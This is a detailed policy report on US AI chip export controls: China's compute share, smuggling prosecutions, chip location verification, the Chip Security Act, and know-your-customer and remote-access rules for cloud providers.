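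A company headquartered in the United States can still send chips to its own data centres in the five countries without a licence, although Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter must report such shipments. This exemption keeps the rule from obstructing American cloud companies and gives them an advantage over local competitors.

The announcement came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expected it to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not.

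The governments concerned mostly avoided openly opposing the rule. Singapore said it doesn't condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). A Thai vice-minister said that Thailand was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, so BIS may still change the details.

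All five countries were in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new requirement is much lighter because it sets no national limit, but a smuggler who can no longer ship easily through Malaysia can look for a country that isn't on the list. BIS will then have to notice the change and add that country. The older rule was designed to avoid this problem.

### Measuring the effect

Whether the controls work depends on what they are for. They were originally meant to hold back China's military, and no national statistic can show whether they have, because an army could probably do a great deal with a few thousand chips. The November rule is meant to make it harder for companies based in China to train advanced models. It is easier to judge the controls by that aim, or by whether the United States keeps a large lead in compute.

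Several groups have measured the American lead in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the compute that China can use at about an eighth of the total. The website *US vs China* compares 850,000 H100 equivalents in American clusters with 110,000 in Chinese ones.

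| Estimate | China's share | What it misses or can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by location | About 10% | Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent; depends on customs records |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips and rented chips |
| ChinaTalk, by access | About 12% | How much Chinese companies actually use |
| *US vs China*, by cluster | About an eighth of the American figure | 80 to 90% of the world's cluster capacity |

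The first three estimates are more consistent than they seem. Chinese companies' 5 per cent share of about 20 million H100 equivalents comes to about a million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips adds another 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Together they make up about 8 per cent of the total, and rented chips could account for most of the remaining gap with ChinaTalk's figure. All of these estimates could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as a minimum because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden from outsiders.

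The controls didn't necessarily cause China's small share, since American companies have also spent far more on AI. The licence applications are better evidence of the controls' effect. Sellers applied to supply 3.4 million chips, most or all of them roughly comparable to the H200. Together, these would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk thinks China has in total. Applicants may well have asked for more than they expected to get, but Chinese companies clearly wanted far more American chips than they had. They have also spent billions stockpiling Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral, even though Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, insists that clusters of Huawei's chips can match the best foreign ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

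The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. *US vs China* cites the Stanford AI Index 2026, which puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the earlier range seems to come from several tests and the later figure from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes easy for every leading model. A Chinese developer can also narrow the gap with little compute by distilling an American model.

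A shortage of compute may show more clearly in how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI, although lower prices and free open models must explain part of that. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. So the controls have probably limited how much AI China can run much more than they have limited the quality of its best models.

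### Rival readings of DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that the export controls had failed. The company had trained the base model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost under $6 million to rent, excluding earlier research. Those who held this view thought the chip shortage had even helped DeepSeek by forcing it to become efficient, much as Hwang had predicted in 2018. SemiAnalysis describes some of these adaptations, such as answering users' requests in large batches and using separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers.

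Defenders of the controls reply that DeepSeek's chips were legal when Nvidia sold them. Nvidia designed the H800 to get around the connection limit in the 2022 rule, and BIS closed that gap a year later. R1 is therefore evidence that the first rule was badly written, but it gives little evidence about whether the later ones work. This is the strongest of the replies, though it can't explain the good Chinese models that have followed.

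DeepSeek's efficiency was also less extraordinary than the headlines suggested. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took perhaps 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, matching it 21 months later would take

2 × 10^25 ÷ 3^1.75 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train its base model, which did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. That puts the company somewhat ahead of the trend in training efficiency, but American developers are also improving their methods, and they can apply both these improvements and everything DeepSeek publishes to many more chips.

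DeepSeek's later experience suggests that compute did hold it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. Export controls have little chance of stopping a clever team with a few thousand good chips from training an excellent model, but they can make it hard for that team to train the next, larger model on schedule and serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

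## Finding chips that have been diverted

Diversion means that a chip ends up with a buyer, or in a country, that the export rules don't allow. Typically a company in a third country buys servers, declares that it will use them itself, and passes them on to China. The people involved use shell companies to hide the real buyer and false paperwork to hide the goods. If a company in Shanghai remotely rents a chip in Malaysia, that isn't diversion in this sense, because the chip stays in Malaysia.

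### How many chips

Before there was much evidence, CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. That would be between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year.

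Their model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. As Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the inputs, there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives

75 sellers × 1,560 chips ≈ 117,000 chips,

which is close to their median. The range for a single seller spans a factor of nearly 60, so the total could hardly be precise. The inputs come mainly from journalists who interviewed sellers. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy, and a seller can easily advertise chips it doesn't have.

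Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents were diverted up to the end of 2025, based on a combination of two calculations. One follows the CNAS model of sellers and gives a median of 700,000. The other gives a median of 530,000. It starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, discounts those claims for error, and scales up to account for undiscovered cases.

| Year | Estimate | Chips smuggled (90% range) | H100 equivalents |
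|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 |

The agreement between the estimates in this table is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's estimate from its count of known cases is more independent, but it relies on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in that count. The estimates are good evidence that many chips are smuggled, but not of how many.

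Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Smugglers would probably have charged more if they had been running serious risks.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The larger of the two cases concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, an employee and an outside broker with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the servers to China, though prosecutors evidently believe most of them went there. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Farrell (2026) reports in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* that the broker signed a plea agreement in September.

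Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand.

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, came under suspicion because it had reportedly imported more Nvidia GPUs than Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025 and that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that any went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

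The US says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and American officials made an in-person check in Singapore with local police in June 2025 (CNA, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But the Commerce Department's own inquiry then stalled, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Stanciuc (*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, 2026). President Trump defended the department's delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, arguing that earlier action could have caused "a blow-up with China" (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026).

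On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) commented, unusually, on an open investigation, which by then was a criminal case led by the Justice Department. On 8 December, prosecutors expanded the Super Micro indictment to include Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. They allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed, helped arrange shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the customers were. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the alleged recipients include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

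These are still allegations. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao and the Super Micro employee are fugitives. Prosecutors are investigating a former Megaspeed executive but haven't charged her, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's Jensen Huang broke the law. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

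The new indictment also links the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI treated them as separate, so it may have counted some chips twice. Prosecutors say that Liaw had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. At eight GPUs per server, a common number, that is about 8,000 chips, so any double counting from this order alone would be small.

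### Customer checks, registries and inspections

Exporters are supposed to catch diversion before it happens. They have to look into "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, and may not deliberately avoid finding out where the goods are going. But Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, who sell to a large network of resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller plans to divert the chips. That gives a company little reason to check more than the law requires.

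Avellar and Grunewald would require exporters to search corporate records for hidden owners when a sale looks risky. These searches could expose a front company, but they can't show what an honest-looking buyer does with the chips after delivery. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes extending control along the shipping route, with certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital documents that are harder to forge.

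BIS has few people to do the checking. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reported that the agency had only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also limit its investigations inside China. Its annual budget was $191 million, and three smuggling cases alone probably made more than twice as much in profit as it spent on enforcement. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that won't be enough, so they want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, although no accreditation system exists yet.

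Data centre inspectors need to know which chips should be there. BIS has records of shipments, but they don't show where each chip is today. A chip registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they moved or sold one. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could require these updates under its existing powers.

With a registry, even a small check can be powerful. Suppose inspectors had the serial numbers of all 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed reportedly imported, and asked to see ten chosen at random. If 50,000 were really missing, the chance of picking at least one of them would be

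1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 ≈ 0.99.

Inspectors have to choose which chips to check from the registry themselves, because an owner who chooses will show them chips it still has. They also have to be sure that the chips are real. According to the Super Micro indictment, the conspirators set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works, and ideally having a running chip identify itself cryptographically.

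They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A company that had smuggled a chosen chip would struggle to get it back in time. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults. But the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

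Video inspections are cheaper. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras, or direct an employee carrying a camera through the building. AI can now generate convincing video, so the auditor should make requests nobody could have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. It works like this:

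1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, and a registry records where the chip is supposed to be.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance, and the signature shows that it came from the right chip.
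5. The landmark uses the delay to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, then

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. If the landmark is in Singapore, a reply this fast means the chip can't be in mainland China. Even Hainan, China's large southern island, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there over fibre would take almost 20 milliseconds.

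A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. If a data centre is 100 km from China, even a landmark next door would need a reply within one millisecond to rule out the chip being in China. A useful system therefore needs many landmarks near places where diversion is likely. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the basic software built into a chip) would cost under $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 300 Nvidia B300 chips.

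A quick reply proves that the chip, or at least something holding its key, was within a certain distance at that moment. It doesn't show who was using the chip or what for. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip could be in China or just on a bad connection. If there is no reply, the chip might be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or on its way to a smuggler.

The method also depends on the security of the keys and landmarks. Someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald add that a fast private connection could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is probably a bigger danger for a system that guesses location from typical internet delays than for one that uses only the physical limit on signal speed, because even a radio signal in a vacuum couldn't travel more than 1,500 km each way in a 10-millisecond round trip.

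Location verification therefore works best as a way for honest owners to show that their chips haven't been diverted. Grunewald and Fist suggest allowing chips to be imported only on condition that their owners regularly prove the chips aren't in China. An owner whose chips stopped replying would have to explain why, and inspectors could concentrate on those cases. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend running timing checks continuously, inspecting by video when something looks wrong, and visiting when doubts are most serious.

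| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forgery |
| Stronger customer checks | Medium | Work only before the sale |
| Video inspection | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive; dummy equipment |
| Random return of chips | High | Needs a registry and secure storage |
| Timing a chip's reply | High | Can't locate chips that are offline |

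Inspections of declared sites can miss activity elsewhere. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. Similarly, checking chips in known data centres can reveal that some are missing, but finding them takes intelligence work or an informant. Grunewald and Fist propose paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does.

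### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Developers have made a basic version of location verification work on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is building its own, which measures communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's version will reportedly come first to Blackwell chips. The software is optional, so it can help a company keep track of its own hardware but is of little use against smugglers, who can leave it off.

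The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the idea on 3 December.

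The defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December, would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former chip designer, recalls the company's representatives saying, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

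Trade associations also want proof that the technology works globally before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that nobody can prove this without deploying the technology globally. This is fair, although a trial in a few countries would be a sensible compromise. Cost is a weaker objection, at least for timing checks, because a few million dollars a year is trivial for Nvidia, but inspections would cost much more.

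A timing check reveals roughly where a chip is and that it is running, but nothing about the customer's data. The same group notes that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use. A full registry is more sensitive because it would show how much compute each company has and where.

Trust is a harder problem. Foreign buyers may fear that a channel required by the US government could do more than report a location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill does not require kill switches, excludes consumer hardware, and bars features that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Those limits help, but buyers still have to trust that the firmware follows them. The US government also has to trust whoever runs the landmarks. If that is Nvidia, the company that profits from a sale also produces the evidence of whether the chips were diverted, so an outside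 auditor should be able to check its measurements.

The effect of the law will depend heavily on how the Commerce Department applies it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examines the committee's March version, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose timing checks or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for inspections they expect, and proposes making the visits random or giving very little notice. Newsroom America lists a third option, in which companies attest to where their chips are. That would add almost nothing, since a company willing to smuggle chips would also be willing to sign a false statement.

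## Checking customers and their work in the cloud

A customer who is barred from buying a chip can still use it over the internet while it stays where its export papers say it is. For example, an engineer in Shanghai can rent servers in Malaysia, send them code and data, and download the trained model a few weeks later. Timing checks and physical inspections would not reveal this, because every chip would be in the right place. But the compute provider knows who pays the bill, or could find out, so governments have started asking providers to check their customers.

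### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, US export controls allowed foreign customers to use AI chips remotely. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that the export regulations didn't cover cloud computing, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. In its view, a company that let foreigners use software on its server exported nothing, as long as they couldn't download the program or receive controlled technology. That reasoning makes sense for accounting software but much less for AI chips, because buyers want the chips for their calculations, and a remote customer gets all of those.

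Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS didn't give one when it announced its new rule. Rented compute could account for the gap of roughly 800,000 H100 equivalents between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates of China's compute, but both estimates are rough, so that figure could easily be off by half.

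Renting also makes domestic rules easier to check. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their providers have separate records of how many chips they used and for how long. Without those records, a state that wants to know whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations has to rely mostly on the developer's own figure.

### Know-your-customer checks

Before moving money for a customer, a bank has to run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to establish who the customer is and who owns or controls it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. At the time, no American cloud provider had to run KYC checks before renting out advanced chips.

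The scheme would apply only to large customers. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can easily convert a customer's bills into a total number of operations and start the checks before that total reaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time, and revising it regularly.

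A customer near the threshold would have to show proof of incorporation and name its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The provider would compare these details with government registries, ask what the compute was for, and find out whether the customer was subletting any of it. It would report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department, such as a company whose funding had no clear source or one that wanted far more compute than the leading models needed. (Egan and Heim add that the check could also stop an AI system from renting compute to run copies of itself, since the system isn't a legal entity.)

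Egan and Heim preferred customer checks to a ban. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited helping anyone in China or Macau use controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim thought a ban would be hard to enforce, cost American providers business, and push Chinese companies towards their own chips or other suppliers. A provider can also end a rental at any time, whereas the United States can't get a chip back once it has reached China. They would have required licences only for above-threshold compute going to organisations on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

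This argument is good, but it slightly overstates how safe renting is. If the provider cuts off access after a training run has finished, the customer still has the model it trained.

Banking also shows that such a duty achieves little without enforcement. American regulators and banks largely ignored the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost far less because it would involve only a few providers and a small number of their customers.

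### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developed the idea beyond identity checks. They compare compute providers with airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to let some people board. A provider could likewise do four jobs for an AI regulator:

- As a *securer*, it protects model weights and other secrets from theft. Good providers already stop most opportunistic attackers, but their defences are almost certainly too weak against hackers working for a government.
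- As a *record keeper*, it stores information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer.
- As a *verifier*, it checks what customers tell it. A developer might say that it is training several small models, and the provider would see whether its use of the chips fits that description.
- As an *enforcer*, it limits or cuts off compute when a customer breaks a rule. It could also refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

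The last two jobs, verification and enforcement, need much more care than the first two. A provider can easily suspend an account, but it can't block a specific model without looking at the customer's code. Heim and colleagues also want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A government may have its own reasons to act, and a suspicious result may warrant only a question.

The biggest weakness of using cloud providers to oversee American developers is that the providers are often not independent of them. Google trains models in its own data centres, while Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a provider profits if the developer moves quickly, and both have a reason to under-report. Heim and colleagues recognise this and suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. They would also apply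 the rules to a company's internal use of its own chips, but the company would then be checking itself, so the regulator would need another source of evidence.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider normally can't read a customer's code or data, and customers wouldn't accept a provider that could. Providers can still learn quite a lot about their customers. Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what information they collect.

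| Information | What it helps to show | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | How hard the chips are working, and whether they share a job | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
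| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | The kind of work, and roughly how many operations it took | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | No | Not applicable |

The billing records are the most useful for enforcing a compute threshold, because they set an upper limit that doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days. Even if every chip ran at its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic the whole time, the total would be

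5,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on those chips without knowing anything about the customer's work. Very few customers use enough chips to need a closer look. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation, though the figure is closer to 38,000 when calculated from the chip's 16-bit speed.

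For those customers, the provider can replace the upper limit with a better estimate by reading counters inside each chip, which record how many instructions it has carried out. Power meters give a rougher estimate, because a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does. The provider also needs to know what kind of work the chips were doing, because even a perfect count of a customer's operations wouldn't show how many went into one model.

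### Telling training from other work

Large training runs have a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate and constantly exchange data with one another, but they send little to the outside world. Chips that serve a chatbot receive requests from outside and are busier at some hours than at others. Heim and colleagues call the task of telling such jobs apart workload classification, and suggest that a provider could do it like this:

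1. List the types of cluster that are large enough to train a frontier model efficiently.
2. Run or simulate known jobs on them, and record the power use, network traffic and chip activity.
3. Use these records to set simple limits or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
4. Ask each customer who rents such a cluster what it is for.
5. Compare the answer with the classifier's result, and investigate if they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

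The best-known test of the third step used data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips in an MIT computing cluster. Classifiers trained on these data distinguished ten neural network designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers have had similar success with scientific computing jobs, sometimes using only power measurements.

These results are encouraging but don't show whether a cloud provider could recognise a frontier training run. In the MIT test, the classifier had to identify which kind of network was running, not whether the customer was training a model or using one. Nobody was trying to fool the classifiers, and in most of these studies researchers ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers use.

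Even a 5 per cent error rate would also make most alarms false when few customers are training frontier models. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers with large clusters, ten of whom are training frontier models, and its classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both groups. It will flag nine or ten of the frontier developers and about 50 other customers, so roughly five of every six alarms will be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a report to the government or a suspended account.

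Reinforcement learning has probably made training runs harder to detect since 2024. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could likely detect large-scale pre-training and inference. But a reinforcement-learning run can consist mostly of inference, since the model has to generate its own attempts at each task. A classifier built only to recognize pre-training could easily mistake most of such a run for ordinary use of a finished model. Heim and colleagues anticipated that training methods would change and wanted providers to keep updating their classifiers.

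A customer can also disguise its work, for example by changing how its chips communicate. This usually slows the job down, but a government that badly wants a model might accept the delay. Classification is therefore most useful for catching careless customers and checking what honest ones declare. When a customer is determined to cheat, the total number of chip-hours is much better evidence.

### From customer checks to export licences

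The United States first tried to identify customers through a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have made American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer. These companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained very large models, as President Biden's executive order had asked.

The proposal was too broad because it covered all foreign customers, including those who wanted only an ordinary web server. An official advisory committee had warned in 2023 that checks on this scale would do little against hackers while harming privacy and American competitiveness. The proposal was also too narrow, since a Chinese company that honestly identified itself could still have trained almost anything. Heim and colleagues point out that the government could make a provider cut off foreign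 customers only where there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity, and that it had no explicit power to stop a training run on the grounds that someone might later misuse the model. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Congress has considered giving BIS a more direct power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the main export-control law so that BIS could regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled chip over a network the way it regulates shipments. The act itself wouldn't ban anything. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026.

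The administration then acted under the existing law. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to supply AI chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. It covers indirect access, so a reseller between the data centre and the customer makes no difference. (The rule's text speaks of "super intelligence" chips, because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

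The licence covers supplying the chips, not renting them out. This lets BIS regulate cloud services without saying outright that renting is an export, but it makes the rule awkward to apply to chips that are already abroad. BIS therefore treats a change of use as a new transfer. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and now starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, the data centre needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original export. An owner also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into foreign equipment, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for products with only a small American component.

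BIS decides on rental applications case by case, whereas it normally presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants to buy the chips. Renting therefore still gets easier treatment, which fits Egan and Heim's point that a provider can end a rental. The rule is otherwise much stricter than they proposed, because it covers every company based in the listed countries, whether or not it is on the Entity List.

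The rule seems to leave out data centres in the United States, since selling them chips isn't an export. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent chips in Virginia without the licence required in Malaysia. This makes some sense because American officials can supervise a provider in Virginia more easily, but no general rule requires the provider to find out who its customers are. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to chips wherever they are.

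### The threshold of 12 million TPP

A "significant" amount means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip speed added up over all the chips. For H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips.

At the rental prices of late November, 758 H100s would cost about $20 million a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, the time they would need to perform 10^26 operations is

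10^26 FLOP ÷ (758 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or more than ten years. A customer just below the limit therefore can't train a frontier model on those chips alone. But it could repeat the training of DeepSeek's base model, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in a little over four months. It could also run a good open model for a large number of users.

This is far below the level Egan and Heim had in mind, since training GPT-4 on 758 H100s would take about two years. The low number makes more sense if BIS also wants to limit inference, and the rule does mention running advanced models as well as training them. But a number this low will also catch many Chinese companies doing ordinary business.

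BIS counts the chips in "linked data centres" together. These centres share resources, balance work and copy each other's data so that they operate as one. Without this rule, a provider could stay under the threshold by putting 700 H100s in each of ten neighbouring buildings. But large cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way. Morrison Foerster advises them to work out whether their whole network might count as one data centre, and whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

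BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. It says they don't pose the same threat. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, so a provider has to know which one its customer is running. This is closer to what the MIT experiment tested, which was telling types of network apart, but here a customer would have a strong reason to disguise a language model as a recommender system. The exemption will probably depend on customers' own statements, with an investigation when something looks wrong.

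Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS's threat to restrict their future chip supplies is probably more effective than a fine. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were lawful "contestable". Operators can reply that BIS had said since 2009 that the export regulations didn't cover cloud computing.

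### Split orders

A customer who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people break a large deposit into several small ones to avoid the report, a federal crime known as structuring. A compute customer could similarly split a large job among accounts under several names or among several providers.

Checks on beneficial owners should catch many of the false names, but splitting an order among providers is harder to detect. Twenty unconnected data centres could each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it 15,000 without any data centre exceeding the limit. The rule on linked data centres may not help, because the sites belong to competitors who don't share work.

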